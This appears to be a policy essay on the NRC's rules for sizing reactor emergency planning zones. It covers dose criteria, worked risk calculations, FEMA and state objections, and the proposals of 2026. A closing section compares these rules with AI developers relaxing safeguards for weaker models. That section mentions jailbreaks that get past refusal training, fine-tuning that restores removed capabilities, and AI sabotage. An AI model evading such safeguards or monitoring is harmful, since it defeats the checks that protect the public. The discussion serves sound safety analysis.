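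Both criteria must hold for the NRC to require a zone. An accident that would give people at the fence 5 rem, but only after several days of warning, meets the first criterion and may fail the second. A very fast accident that would give them half a rem fails the first. In either case the applicant can propose a plant with no plume zone if it submits an analysis showing which criterion is not met.

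The rule also sets no fixed planning zone for contaminated food. In the 1970s, authorities might not have been able to find contaminated produce and remove it from the market, so it made sense to plan for a large area in advance. The NRC considers that federal and state laboratories and response teams can now do this wherever it is needed. Contaminated food also exposes people more slowly than a plume does. Applicants must still describe the resources available for this work.

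### How much warning is enough

The second criterion was a late addition. Under it, the NRC assumes that people near the plant need predetermined, prompt measures unless the applicant demonstrates otherwise. To do so, the applicant has to compare the timing of possible accidents with the plant's ability to recognise them, assess them and notify the authorities, and show that officials would have time to decide on the right action without a plan that starts automatically.

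The rule does not specify how much time would satisfy the NRC. The agency offers one precedent, from a 1988 rule on loading fuel and testing new reactors at low power. It judged then that 10 hours, from the event that starts the accident to the start of a possible major release, was a reasonable time for offsite authorities to act without a prearranged response. Applicants will naturally cite this figure, though the NRC presents it as an example. The 1988 judgment also relied on the fact that accidents during low-power testing are much less likely and much less severe than at full power, and an applicant whose plant will run at full power for decades can make only part of that argument.

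NuScale also cannot substitute its 72 hours for the 10 hours, because the 72-hour figure assumes that the passive systems work. The accidents that matter for an evacuation zone are those in which part of those systems has failed, so an analyst has to calculate the time to release separately for each one. That time is measured from the initiating event, so some of it is lost if nobody notices the event immediately, which is a real possibility with boron dilution.

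### Why "credible accidents" disappeared from the rule

The version of the rule that the NRC published for comment in 2020 defined the zone as the area where the dose would exceed 1 rem in a "spectrum of credible accidents". Commenters asked what that phrase meant. The rule's effect depended mostly on the answer, because a designer who could classify an accident as incredible would no longer have to plan for it.

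The NRC removed the phrase instead of defining it. It explained that applicants already have to decide in their safety analysis which accidents are credible, and that its staff already review that decision along with the likelihood and consequences of each event, so emergency planning reviewers can use the result. The agency replaced the phrase with the considerations now listed in the first criterion, and added the second criterion to tie the zone to its practical purpose.

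This is tidier, and it prevents two groups of reviewers from applying different tests of credibility to the same plant. It does not settle how unlikely an accident must be before planners can ignore it. The NRC wrote that an applicant arrives at "the spectrum of accidents" on which to base the zone by considering likelihood together with the sequence of events. The applicant now makes that judgment in the safety analysis, where few residents or emergency officials are likely to look for it.

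### From accident to dose

New designs differ too much for the NRC to calculate source terms for all of them in advance, so it published a general method in Appendix A of Regulatory Guide 1.242. The staff modelled the method on the 1978 calculation, as far as they could reconstruct how the task force had done it. Applicants can use another method if they can justify it.

An applicant begins with the accidents in its safety analysis. For a water-cooled reactor, these should include severe accidents in which the core melts and milder design-basis accidents. The applicant should also consider earthquakes and other external events, accidents that involve several modules, and every other source of radioactive material that might require a prompt response. It can then exclude accidents that are too unlikely or too slow, but it must give a technical basis. The guide sets no numerical frequency cutoff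 for excluding an accident.

Estimates of very low accident frequencies are uncertain, so the NRC wants applicants to look at the whole range to avoid dropping accidents too readily when sizing the zone. If the average estimate falls below the cut-off but the upper end of the range lies above it, the applicant should consider keeping the accident. Dropped accidents should stay in the risk assessment so that analysts can check for cliff edges, where a slightly worse accident has a far larger consequence.

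The next step is to estimate a source term for each remaining accident. Analysts generally use computer codes that simulate how fuel melts and how radioactive material travels through the plant, settles on surfaces or escapes. They may rely only on safety-related equipment for design-basis accidents, but for more severe accidents they can count any equipment that would work under the conditions. This includes some equipment that NuScale did not classify as safety-related, so a reviewer should check whether a small calculated release depends on batteries or pumps that the applicant described elsewhere as unnecessary.

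Then come the weather and the plume. An applicant can sample a range of conditions at the site or choose pessimistic ones, in which case it has to check that the combination really is pessimistic. The usual model treats the plume as a cloud that spreads sideways and upwards in a bell-shaped pattern as the wind carries it. For a steady release at ground level, the concentration on the plume's centreline is

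C = Q / (π × u × σy × σz)

where Q is the rate of release, u is the wind speed, and σy and σz measure the plume's width and height. Both grow with distance. If the width grows as distance to the power 0.9 and the height as distance to the power 0.6, the concentration falls as distance to the power 1.5. The real calculation also has to deal with changes of wind, turbulence around buildings, and rain, which washes material out of the air and onto the ground.

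Analysts use the concentrations to calculate the dose to a person who breathes the passing air and is exposed to radiation from the cloud and the ground. They assume that this person does nothing to avoid exposure for 96 hours. If they assumed that people evacuate, the calculated dose would be lower, and the applicant could argue that it needs no evacuation plan based on a dose that already assumes evacuation.

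In the last step, the applicant combines the results for the different accidents. For design-basis accidents, it can plot dose against distance as if the accident had happened. For more severe accidents, it can weight the results by frequency and report how likely the dose is to exceed 1 rem at each distance. The combined result should be consistent with the 1978 analysis and give similar confidence that the zone is large enough.

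In 2022, a year before the rule was final, the NRC approved a topical report containing NuScale's own method for sizing the plume zone. The method draws on a 2013 white paper by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, which proposed combining the 1978 dose tests with the modern risk assessments that small-reactor designers were preparing. The NRC reviewed that paper but did not endorse it. NuScale's method takes accident sequences from the plant's risk assessment, screens them by frequency, and compares the calculated doses with tests like those of 1978, which are stricter for ordinary accidents than for the worst ones. As with NuScale's report on electrical systems, the NRC approved only the method. An owner must still run the calculation with its own site's weather and boundary, and the screening is reliable only if the risk assessment is.

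### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real plant. The site boundary is 400 metres from the reactor, and dose falls as distance to the power 1.5. If an accident gives D rem at the boundary, the dose at r metres is D × (400 / r)^1.5, and it drops to 1 rem at

r = 400 × D^(2/3) metres

Suppose the plant has two possible severe accidents. The milder one has an estimated frequency of 1 in a million per year and gives 3 rem at the boundary, with the 1-rem line at about 830 metres. The rarer one has an estimated frequency of 5 in 100 million per year and gives 40 rem at the boundary. Its 1-rem line is at about 4.7 kilometres and encloses more than 30 times the area.

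If the applicant uses a cut-off of 1 in 10 million per year, the rarer accident falls below it and the zone ends at 830 metres. But suppose the estimate is uncertain by a factor of ten either way. The upper end is then 5 in 10 million, well above the cut-off, and under the NRC's guide the applicant should consider keeping the accident. Even then, the zone depends on which test the applicant applies to it:

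| Treatment of the rarer accident | Zone radius |
| --- | --- |
| Dropped, because the average estimate is below the cut-off | 830 m |
| Kept, with a limit of 1 rem at the edge of the zone | 4.7 km |
| Kept, with only life-threatening doses ruled out beyond the zone | 830 m |

The last row follows the 1978 approach to the worst core melts. Forty rem over four days is a serious dose but far below the few hundred rem that can kill within weeks, so the rarer accident passes even at the fence. An applicant could therefore include the accident, call the analysis complete and still arrive at the small zone.

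Errors in the other inputs matter less than whether the rarer accident is counted. Doubling the release moves the 1-rem line out by 59%. If a single earthquake caused the milder accident in six modules at once, and the doses added up to 18 rem at the boundary, the line would move from 830 metres to 2.7 kilometres. That change is large enough to justify checking how NuScale extended its single-module risk assessment to whole plants.

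Another choice is whether to express the probabilities per year or as the chance given a severe accident. At 2 kilometres, only the rarer accident exceeds 1 rem. The same inputs put the chance of this at 1 in 20 million per year, or about 5% if the plant has a severe accident. In 1978 the task force used probabilities conditional on a core melt. The guide refers applicants to that analysis but also calls for them to discuss the combined effect of accident frequency and weather, which gives a probability per year.

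For NuScale, it matters a great deal whether the cut-off is absolute or conditional on a core melt. The 1978 analysis included outcomes with a probability as low as 0.1% given a core melt. It used a core-melt frequency of 5 in 100,000 per year, so its lowest absolute frequency was 5 in 100 million per year. NuScale's 2020 estimate for all core damage in a US600 module was 3 in 10 billion per year, less than a hundredth of that. An applicant who used the old figure as an absolute cut-off would therefore exclude every core melt in the module before estimating any doses. Under the conditional reading, core melts count however rare they are. This reading seems closer to the task force's approach, since it wanted to know how far away people would need protection if the accidents it studied happened.

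### Whether calculated risk can support the decision

Critics of dose-based zones object mainly to the accident frequencies, because no operating record can confirm them. If 100 modules each ran for 60 years without core damage, those 6,000 module-years would show, by a standard statistical rule and with 95% confidence, only that the frequency of core damage was below about 1 in 2,000 per year. A cut-off of 1 in 10 million is 5,000 times lower. NuScale has no operating modules and therefore no operating record yet.

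The 10-mile zone also came from calculated risk, as supporters of the rule can fairly point out. Nobody had observed enough reactor-years in 1978 to confirm a core-melt frequency of 5 in 100,000, and the Reactor Safety Study offered the best estimate available. But an error in that frequency would have changed the distance very little, because the task force looked at what would happen given a core melt. An applicant that uses a frequency to exclude an accident from the analysis altogether needs that frequency to be right.

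Accidents missing from the model are a harder problem. The uncertainty range in the NRC's guide covers only sequences that analysts have identified, so it would not account for boron dilution, which was missing from NuScale's risk assessment of the US600. With a cut-off of 1 in 10 million per year, a zone calculation based on that assessment would have left dilution out, while one based on even Lu's lowest estimate, 3.3 in 10 million, would have included it. Lu's estimate may well be too high, but no uncertainty range in NuScale's model would have revealed the disagreement.

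If the same risk assessment justifies leaving out safety-grade power and shrinking the zone, one such omission can weaken both layers of protection. The NRC addresses this in its guide by telling applicants to consider defence in depth, maintain safety margins and look for cliff edges among the accidents they have dropped. This is good advice, and such a check should find accidents like the rarer one in the worked example. It is less clear what an applicant must do after finding a cliff edge. The NRC also points out that protecting the public does not depend on having a zone, since every operator must still be able to assess an accident, notify the authorities and recommend action. Some emergency agencies doubted that this was enough.

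The best reply to the critics is that a small core contains less radioactive material, which remains true whatever errors the risk assessment contains, including in its accident frequencies. A US460 module produces about a twelfth of a large reactor's heat. If it released the same fraction of its radioactive material as a large reactor, and dose fell with distance as in the worked example, a 10-mile zone would shrink to about 1.9 miles (3 kilometres), or to about 6.3 miles if all six modules released together. This scaling is crude, because the 10-mile zone was partly a matter of judgment, but it distinguishes the relief that comes from size from the relief that needs other evidence.

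By the same arithmetic, Fort St. Vrain would have needed about 4.3 miles and Big Rock Point about 1.9, but both received 5. The NRC was evidently willing to allow smaller zones for smaller plants, but it rounded up for the smallest. To shrink the zone from 2 or 3 kilometres to a fence at 400 metres, an applicant has to show that the containment and the pool would hold back most of the release, that the release would be slow, or that the accident is too rare to count. The first two are physical claims that experiments can test, at least in part. The third is the weakest, and a reviewer can find out how much the result depends on it by asking for the zone to be calculated with and without the excluded accidents.

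### The proposal to extend the rule

On 1 July 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed to open the 2023 framework to all reactor types, including the large water-cooled plants previously left out, and to make zones more flexible. The change is one of 17 in a 553-page package, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The NRC wrote the package in response to Executive Order 14300, in which the president told the agency in May 2025 to revise its regulations wholesale. To justify the zones, the NRC argues that planners should choose protective actions that do more good than harm, and that authorities could still expand a response beyond the zone if conditions required it.

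Owners of large plants can't use reactor size to justify a smaller zone. A 3,000 MW reactor contains as much radioactive material as the ones the task force considered in 1978, so an owner will have to rely on better evidence about how much would escape, how quickly and how often. The operating record of large plants helps in estimating the failure rates of ordinary equipment, but it provides little evidence about the rarest accidents.

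Another part of the package may affect zones indirectly. The NRC wants to define design-basis and beyond-design-basis events so that safety assessments focus on "credible, realistic risks", with thresholds based on data. Applicants draw the accidents for their zone calculation from the safety analysis, so a threshold there could determine which accidents emergency planners consider. That would bring back the word "credible", which the agency removed from the zone rule in 2023, but with numerical thresholds. It would matter a good deal whether those thresholds allow for uncertainty.

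NRC chairman Ho Nieh said in July that he expected the commission to review a final version around the end of the year or early in 2027. The rule was evidently still pending in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule, on using test data from government demonstration reactors, as the first major change to reactor regulations that the agency had completed under the order.

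## Deciding which emergency preparations stay when the zone ends at the site boundary

A plant still needs an emergency plan even if its owner's analysis supports a planning zone no larger than the site, or no zone at all. The requirements are in 10 CFR 50.160, which the NRC added in 2023 as an alternative to its older planning rules. For such a plant, they mostly concern the site itself, and the owner no longer has to make advance arrangements for the people who live outside it.

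### What falls away and what stays

Schrader's *NRC Emergency Preparedness for Small Modular Reactors and Other New Technologies* sorts the paragraphs of 50.160 into those for plants with onsite plans only and those for plants that also need offsite plans. The table uses the same division and adds details from the NRC's notice of the final rule.

| Preparation | Zone extends beyond the site | No zone, or zone ends at the site boundary |
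| --- | --- | --- |
| State, local and tribal radiological plans | Owner submits them with the application | Not required |
| Findings by the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) on those plans | Required | Not required |
| Evacuation time estimate | Required | Not required |
| Public alert system | Required | Not required, but the owner must be able to inform the public |
| Drills | Onsite and offsite organisations | Onsite only; the owner may let outside agencies join |
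| Notifying outside authorities | Primary and backup channels, with a stated time limit | Owner keeps the ability to notify and decides what arrangements are appropriate |
| Dose assessment | On site, plus projections beyond the fence | On site, plus the size of any release |
| Advice on protecting the public | Required | Required, as conditions warrant |
| Classifying events and limiting damage | Required | Required |
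| Contaminated food and water | Plan describes who can test and quarantine | Same |
| Site training for outside responders | Required | Required |
| Study of hazards from neighbouring facilities | Required | Required |

The last column is the same for a plant with no zone and one whose zone ends at the site boundary, except that the owner of the second plant must also describe the zone's boundary in its plan.

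The owner of a plant whose zone ends at the site boundary must still be able to advise outside authorities on protecting the public, but only plants with a larger zone are specifically required to project doses beyond the fence. Even if staff know how much material has escaped, they need weather data and a dispersion model to predict where it will go. A reviewer should ask how the owner would produce that advice.

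The final rule strengthened the list in one respect. Under the NRC's 2020 proposal, only owners with a larger zone had to train outside responders on the site and keep their emergency contacts and procedures up to date. The final rule applies both duties to all owners. This is sensible because a plant without an offsite zone still relies on the local fire brigade, police and ambulance service to respond on site.

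Under 50.160 the owner chooses the frequency and scenarios of its drills and describes the scenarios in its plan, whereas older plants follow an eight-year cycle of exercises. The owner must hold a first exercise within the two years before it receives an operating licence or, under a combined licence, before it loads fuel. Between exercises, it sets performance objectives every quarter and keeps two years of results for the NRC to inspect. It needs NRC approval for any change that would make the plan less effective.

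The NRC calls this approach performance-based, meaning that it judges whether staff can do the job and pays less attention to how they wrote the plan. This should give better evidence than paperwork about the people on site, but it gives none about the surrounding county, which need not take part.

### The savings

The NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for the Final Rule* estimates that the rule will produce modest net savings of $7.98 million to $14.9 million. Both figures come from the same forecast, but the lower one discounts future savings at 7% a year and the higher one at 3%.

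For a developer, the larger attraction is probably being able to build near a factory or town without first persuading every surrounding county to maintain a radiological plan for decades, though this benefit depends on where the plant is built.

### General emergency plans as the fallback

The NRC argues that if anyone outside such a plant ever needed protection, state and local governments could provide it with the plans they already have for floods, fires and chemical spills. Emergency managers call this all-hazards planning. Every state has an organisation for it, and the NRC points to two decades of national work on common procedures and to newer technology such as FEMA's public alert and warning system.

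The agency also cited its own practice. It licenses research reactors, fuel factories and stores of spent fuel without requiring dedicated offsite plans or findings from FEMA. In a few cases it had exempted other licensees from offsite planning, partly because they showed that doses at the site boundary would stay below the levels at which officials should act.

These precedents support the principle, but they give weaker support for applying it to a power plant. The guidance for research reactors covers reactors producing up to 50 MW of heat, and even for these it includes zones extending up to 800 metres from the area the reactor's staff control. One US460 module produces five times that much heat, and a full plant produces thirty times as much. An owner may be able to show that the module would release a much smaller share of its radioactive material, but that evidence would then justify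 having no offsite plan, and the comparison with research reactors would add little.

Another part of the NRC's reasoning has a similar weakness. The agency wrote that its rules already reflect confidence in state and local responders, and cited 10 CFR 50.47(c)(1)(iii). That provision applies when governments refuse to help plan for an emergency at a nuclear plant. It lets the NRC assume that officials would do their best in a real emergency, but the agency judges that response together with the measures the plant's owner has prepared to compensate for the missing government plan. At a plant whose zone ends at the site boundary, the owner has no duty to prepare such measures.

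The argument is stronger for food and water. The NRC listed three outbreaks in which American authorities traced contaminated products and took them off the market without a planning zone: spinach in 2006, eggs in 2010, and fungal meningitis in 2012. The meningitis outbreak is an odd example, since its source was an injected medicine. In all three, the authorities acted after people had fallen ill. After a reactor accident, they would know about the release before people fell ill, so they should have more time to organise a quarantine.

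### Objections from FEMA, states and advocacy groups

For a plant with a 10-mile zone, FEMA judges whether state and local plans are adequate and whether the governments could carry them out. The NRC reviews those findings before it licenses the plant. FEMA would lose this role if the zone ended at the site boundary. It objected in a July 2020 comment that state and local preparedness in that case is "not demonstrated in any meaningful sense."

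The NRC replied that the rule leaves FEMA's general authority over emergency management untouched and that states and counties keep their own responsibilities. It also offered them technical advice. The reply was accurate about who would be responsible for responding to a radiological accident, but it did not address FEMA's question of how anyone would know that a county could respond.

In a September 2020 comment, New Jersey objected to the all-hazards argument itself. It said that all-hazards planning does not adequately address what is unique about a radiological incident, and that it was "not prudent" to assume officials could scale up such planning effectively. The state wanted defence in depth for unlikely but severe accidents.

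The NRC answered that the general capabilities of emergency organisations are not specific to radiation. Police can close roads, and people can evacuate, whatever the hazard. But a general plan may lack measures that the NRC lists among offsite duties for plants with larger zones. These include devices that record each person's dose, limits on how long someone may stay in a contaminated area, escorts trained in radiation protection, and checks and decontamination for people on their way out. Farmers may need all of this to go back and feed their animals. A county with no other nuclear facility has little reason to keep the equipment or train people to use it, so New Jersey had a point about everything after the initial evacuation.

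Tribal governments and organisations also commented. Under the final rule, an applicant whose zone extends beyond the site must submit the emergency plans of participating tribes along with those of states and counties. A participating tribe is a federally recognised one that has joined FEMA's radiological programme and has its own plan. If the zone ends at the site boundary, a tribe, like a county, may plan for an accident, but the application does not depend on whether it does.

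Advocacy groups opposed the change more broadly. Beyond Nuclear's *NRC seeks to shrink, even eliminate, dedicated offsite emergency planning* (2020) described the proposal as an attempt to end offsite preparedness requirements around a new generation of reactors. The Union of Concerned Scientists had been urging the NRC since 2013 not to weaken emergency planning for small reactors. Jeff Baran, then an NRC commissioner, also opposed the rule.

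The Department of Energy, which promotes new reactors, wrote to the NRC strongly supporting a framework based on doses and consequences, and considered it crucial for the industry. FEMA, which has to manage the response if the framework proves wrong, opposed it. Each agency's position matches its responsibilities so closely that it should count for little without the reasons behind it.

### Whether the last layer is still independent

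Most of these objections rest on the same argument, that emergency planning exists in case the designers are wrong, so the designers' own analysis should not decide whether anyone plans.

NRC staff accept that emergency preparedness is a separate layer of protection. In *Setting a Course for the Future of Emergency Preparedness*, Smith, the agency's senior adviser on the subject, calls it "an independent layer of defense in depth". In an account of its recent rule changes, the NRC also described it as an essential part of defence in depth, to be applied in proportion to each facility's hazards. The dispute is over whether a layer can be independent if its size depends on the analysis of the layers before it.

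A small calculation shows why critics care. The numbers are illustrative. Suppose an owner's analysis puts the chance of a release that would give people outside the fence more than 1 rem at 1 in 100 million per year. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that the analysis has missed something important, and that the true frequency would then be 1 in 100,000 per year. The overall frequency is

0.99 × 10⁻⁸ + 0.01 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per year,

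or about 1 in 9 million. Some 91% of that comes from the possibility that the analysis is wrong. An owner who relies on the analysis to end the zone at the fence therefore has no offsite plan for most of the remaining risk. The 1% is not extravagant, given that NuScale's risk assessment of the US600 left out boron dilution.

But the NRC can use the same calculation to reply that one in 9 million per year is still a very low frequency, and that a dose of a few rem causes no immediate illness, only a slightly higher chance of cancer later. If the worst release a plant could physically produce would give its neighbours a few rem, a permanent evacuation plan benefits them very little, even if the analysis is wrong about how often releases happen. But the plan could help them a great deal if they could receive 100 rem.

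So the critics' argument is persuasive mainly for a plant that reaches the fence by treating its worst accidents as too rare to count.

In a separate NRC rulemaking on plants that have shut down for good, FEMA wanted formal offsite preparedness to continue until the owner had moved all the spent fuel out of its cooling pool and into dry casks. That is a physical condition that anyone can check directly, unlike an accident frequency of 1 in 100 million per year.

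The rule also removes a second kind of independence. Without FEMA's findings, the owner writes the analysis, the NRC reviews it, and no other federal agency has to assess whether the surrounding area could cope. A state can ask to join the owner's drills or run its own, but it would need the money and the will to prepare for an accident that the NRC has decided needs no special preparation. The NRC could keep some of this outside check by asking the owner to fund an occasional joint exercise with the nearest county, even where no zone extends into it. That would cost far less than a full offsite programme and would address FEMA's complaint about evidence.

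### The Clinch River precedent

The NRC accepted smaller zones in principle before it had a rule for them. When the commissioners approved work on the rule in 2015, they told the staff to be ready to use exemptions for any small reactor application that arrived before the rule was finished. TVA, the federally owned power company, submitted one. It wanted an early site permit for Clinch River, which would settle questions about the location before TVA chose a reactor.

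TVA could not calculate the size of an emergency planning zone before selecting a plant, so it asked the NRC to approve a method for calculating it. It prepared two versions of the main features of an emergency plan, one for a zone ending at the site boundary and one for a 2-mile zone. It used information on NuScale's design to show that at least one small reactor could qualify for the site-boundary zone. *NRC Staff Agrees Small Modular Reactors Won't Need Large-Scale Emergency Zones*, an account by the industry's trade association, NEI, reports that the staff agreed in 2018 that such scalable zones were feasible. The NRC issued the permit in December 2019, with exemptions from the standard 10-mile requirement.

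At Clinch River, the NRC accepted that a plant could have an emergency planning zone ending at the site boundary if its eventual design kept doses low enough, and it left the demonstration to a later application. People in the industry often overlook this condition and cite the decision as proof that the NRC will accept such a zone. NuScale's 2017 approval on electrical systems was conditional in the same way, and its conditions are also easy to overlook.

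TVA has since chosen GE Vernova Hitachi's reactor for the site, so the analysis based on NuScale's design can't determine the size of the emergency planning zone for the plant TVA will build.

### How developers have used the rule since 2023

The developers of X-energy's plant in Texas expect an emergency planning zone with a 400-metre radius. It would cover about half a square kilometre, compared with more than 800 for a 10-mile zone. Whether the owner has any offsite duties will depend on whether the zone stays inside the site.

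An applicant for a construction permit has to submit its zone analysis and describe preliminary emergency plans. The NRC makes its main finding later, before it issues an operating licence, when it must find reasonable assurance that people can and will take adequate protective measures in an emergency. By then the project's developers should have better data on their fuel, but they will also have built much of the plant, so a larger zone would be more awkward for everyone.

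Holtec planned to request an exemption to use 50.160 for its SMR-300, which exceeded the rule's upper limit. The rule covers a water-cooled reactor only if it meets the NRC's definition of a small modular reactor. Holtec presented the plan to the agency in March 2025, according to *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff Response to SMR, LLC*. Although one purpose of the 2023 rule was to reduce the need for exemptions, Holtec, an early user, needed one to use it.

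The NRC adapted the limit from its regulations on annual fees, where 1,000 MW of heat corresponds to about 300 MW of electricity, so the limit has little to do with radiation. A reactor slightly above it is not noticeably more dangerous than one slightly below. Holtec's request therefore seems reasonable, as long as the company does the same dose analysis as everyone else and does not treat the exemption as evidence for a small zone.

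The NRC has also included the 2023 duties in Part 53, its separate licensing framework for reactors of any technology. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Stakeholder Consensus on Proposed Part 53 Major Topics* (2025) noted that the proposed version incorporated the new emergency preparedness rules. At a public meeting on advanced reactors, NRC staff reviewed lessons from the first licensing reviews and asked for suggestions for future workshops, so the agency evidently considers the practice unsettled.

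### What the proposal of July 2026 would change

Section 50.160 had not changed under Executive Order 14300 by late October 2026. A rule on demonstration-reactor data, which gHale reported that month, could affect emergency planning zones indirectly. If a demonstration measures how well a fuel retains radioactive material, a developer can use the result in its dose analysis, though the NRC will still evaluate the commercial plant independently.

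The package that the NRC proposed in July would open 50.160 to every reactor and loosen some of the duties. Power Magazine reported that owners would get more flexibility over exercises before startup, public alert systems and changes to their emergency plans. The NRC would keep the requirement for reasonable assurance that people can and will take adequate protective measures. The agency's summary of the package, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, describes the provisions the NRC would remove as prescriptive language of lesser safety significance.

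The whole package would save an estimated $1.86 billion before discounting, or $802 million at a 7% discount rate. These totals cover much more than emergency planning, so they don't show how much the planning changes alone would save. The safety effect of the planning changes will depend on which plants use them. Communities near existing large plants have had alert systems and joint exercises for decades. Ending those would remove arrangements that already work, whereas a new small plant would just open without them.

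The NRC has long preferred to put reactors where few people live. Another part of the package would keep that preference but allow a plant in a more densely populated area, including a centre of more than about 25,000 residents, if the applicant showed that the benefits to society, such as reusing a retired coal plant's infrastructure, justified the added risks. If the emergency planning zone also ended at the site boundary, a reactor could stand in a town whose authorities had no duty to plan for an accident there. That may be fine for a very small reactor. But the more people live just outside the fence, the more people a mistake in the dose analysis could harm, so the comparison of risks and benefits should include the absence of an offsite plan.

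The siting proposal also contains a test that would answer much of the critics' objection if the NRC used it for emergency planning. To qualify for simpler site studies, an applicant would have to show that an unmitigated accident would give a dose of less than 25 rem at the edge of the exclusion area, the land around the reactor that the owner controls. "Unmitigated" means that the systems that would normally limit the release are assumed not to work, because the NRC reasons that one earthquake or flood could disable all of them at once.

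The same method could be used to decide whether people outside the site need an emergency plan, but with the zone rule's limit of 1 rem, since 25 rem would be far too high. An owner could calculate the unmitigated dose at the site boundary and drop offsite planning only if that dose, too, stayed below 1 rem or arrived slowly enough for officials to respond. Fewer plants would qualify than under the present rule, but an accident sequence missing from the risk assessment would matter much less.

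## Identifying which AI safeguards can be relaxed for a less capable model

NRC rules require every plant to have the full set of protections unless the agency agrees that a particular design can do without one. AI developers mostly add strong safeguards only once a model reaches a stated level of dangerous capability, so a weaker model needs no exemption to go without them. Whether that is reasonable depends on what each safeguard is for and how well the developer knows that the model is weak.

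### What each safeguard protects against

The table lists the main safeguards against misuse. Its last column gives the protections that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had for its weaker models in early 2026, according to the chapter on known chemical and biological weapons in its *Risk Report* (2026). A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse.

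| Safeguard | What it protects against | Weaker Claude models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal training | A user who simply asks for dangerous help | Kept |
| Misuse classifiers | A user who gets past the refusals with a jailbreak | Not among the baseline protections |
| Monitoring after the fact | Misuse that faster filters miss | Not among the baseline protections |
| Customer checks | Someone who poses as a legitimate researcher to get unfiltered access | Not among the baseline protections |
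| Limits on fine-tuning | A customer who trains the refusals away | Kept, with a few exceptions |
| Protection of model weights | A thief who runs a stolen copy without the developer's filters | Baseline security |
| Withholding weights from release | Anyone who strips the safeguards from a downloaded copy | Kept |
| Incident response | A jailbreak or stolen password that stays useful for long | Reporting channels and a bug bounty |

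Misuse classifiers are separate AI models that check requests and answers in real time and can block the answers. Anthropic relies on them because well-known jailbreaks get past most models' refusal training. The company expects that a non-expert trying to make a biological weapon would need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months. It therefore worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work on almost any question in the field, and pays outside hackers up to $45,000 for a new one.

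Some safeguards exist only because of others. Anthropic vets customers largely to decide who may use Claude without the classifiers, and one life sciences company can have up to 10,000 such exemptions. A model without classifiers needs no exemptions, so dropping the classifiers also removes the main reason for vetting. NuScale's classification of its power systems had a similar effect on other requirements.

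A developer may also drop a safeguard for reasons unrelated to the model's capability. An October 2024 plan that Anthropic (2026) still has on its policy page included four layers of defence, one of which was slower classifiers that check conversations afterwards. By February 2026 the company had given this layer less emphasis because it had not found the results useful enough to act on. So an outsider can't assume that a developer has shown a missing safeguard to be unnecessary.

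Incident response limits further misuse but can't undo what has already happened. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how the company banned a user who had built a phone surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform already ran on other models on local computers, so the ban did not affect it.

A classifier guards capabilities that a model has, but limits on fine-tuning (further training on new examples) and protection of the weights also stop people from restoring a capability that it lacks by design. A customer or thief could train the model on the missing material, and their chances of success depend on how the developer removed it. A model's current inability is therefore a good reason to drop the filter on its answers but a much weaker reason to release its weights.

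### What the company frameworks waive

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), last revised in July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make known weapons. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones. For models that reach CB-1, Anthropic promises to maintain AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, including classifiers, customer vetting, bug bounties and stronger security. Models below CB-1 get the ASL-2 baseline shown in the table. For models that reach CB-2, Anthropic would apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses.

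Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI similarly tracks capabilities that could cause severe harm, including biological and chemical ones. A model rated "High" needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" also needs them during development. A model rated below High is subject to neither requirement. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework remained the foundation of its approach when it published a separate document on compliance with Californian and European rules. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, also ties security and deployment measures to critical capability levels.

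All three companies therefore relax safeguards based on a model's measured capability, and none has a rule for relaxing them based on how the model was built. Anthropic leaves the most room for such a rule. It found fixed lists of future controls too rigid, so it now asks for "a strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely. For sabotage by AI systems themselves, it accepts that an early argument may "rely heavily on capability limitations". A developer could try to base such an argument on filtered training data, but the policy has no criteria for judging it.

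The companies also allow relief for reasons unrelated to the model's safety. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if rivals release high-risk systems without comparable safeguards, according to *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. Anthropic may partly justify going ahead by citing the risk that other companies' models already pose. If that argument is a major part of the justification, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. The NRC has no equivalent form of relief and would not excuse one plant from having an evacuation plan because another plant lacked one.

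### What the European rules waive

Companies can use the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out commitments for models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones.

Companies normally have to let independent evaluators test their models, but can skip this step for a model that is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the comparison is based on benchmark scores and characteristics such as architecture, and that a company usually has this information only about its own models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, a company may also not have to publish summaries of its safety documents for a model that is similarly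 safe or safer.

This provision considers how a developer built the model, but only to check that it resembles the approved one. A version of an approved model trained with biology data filtered out could plausibly qualify, since it would have the same architecture and lower biology scores. But the developer would then face less outside scrutiny, and an outside test is one of the better ways to find out whether the capability is missing. FEMA objected to the emergency planning rule on similar grounds, because relief for the plant also removed the agency that checked on the surrounding county.

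The Code's security exemption is broader. It lets a company leave a model's weights unprotected if the model is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download, on the reasoning that a thief would gain nothing new. That reasoning holds if the public model is at least as good at every dangerous task, but a model can be weaker overall and still better at one of them. The exemption also depends entirely on what other developers release, so if one of them publishes the weights of a dangerous model, others can stop protecting models that are nearly as dangerous.

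Two of the Code's introductory principles bear on designed inability. Samwald and colleagues write that companies deserve recognition if they achieve equal or better safety by more efficient means. This principle resembles the NRC's exemption rule, 10 CFR 50.12, but does not itself waive any requirement. They also write that companies will often need state-of-the-art measures unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out the risk. This standard is hard to meet because a test can miss a capability the model has.

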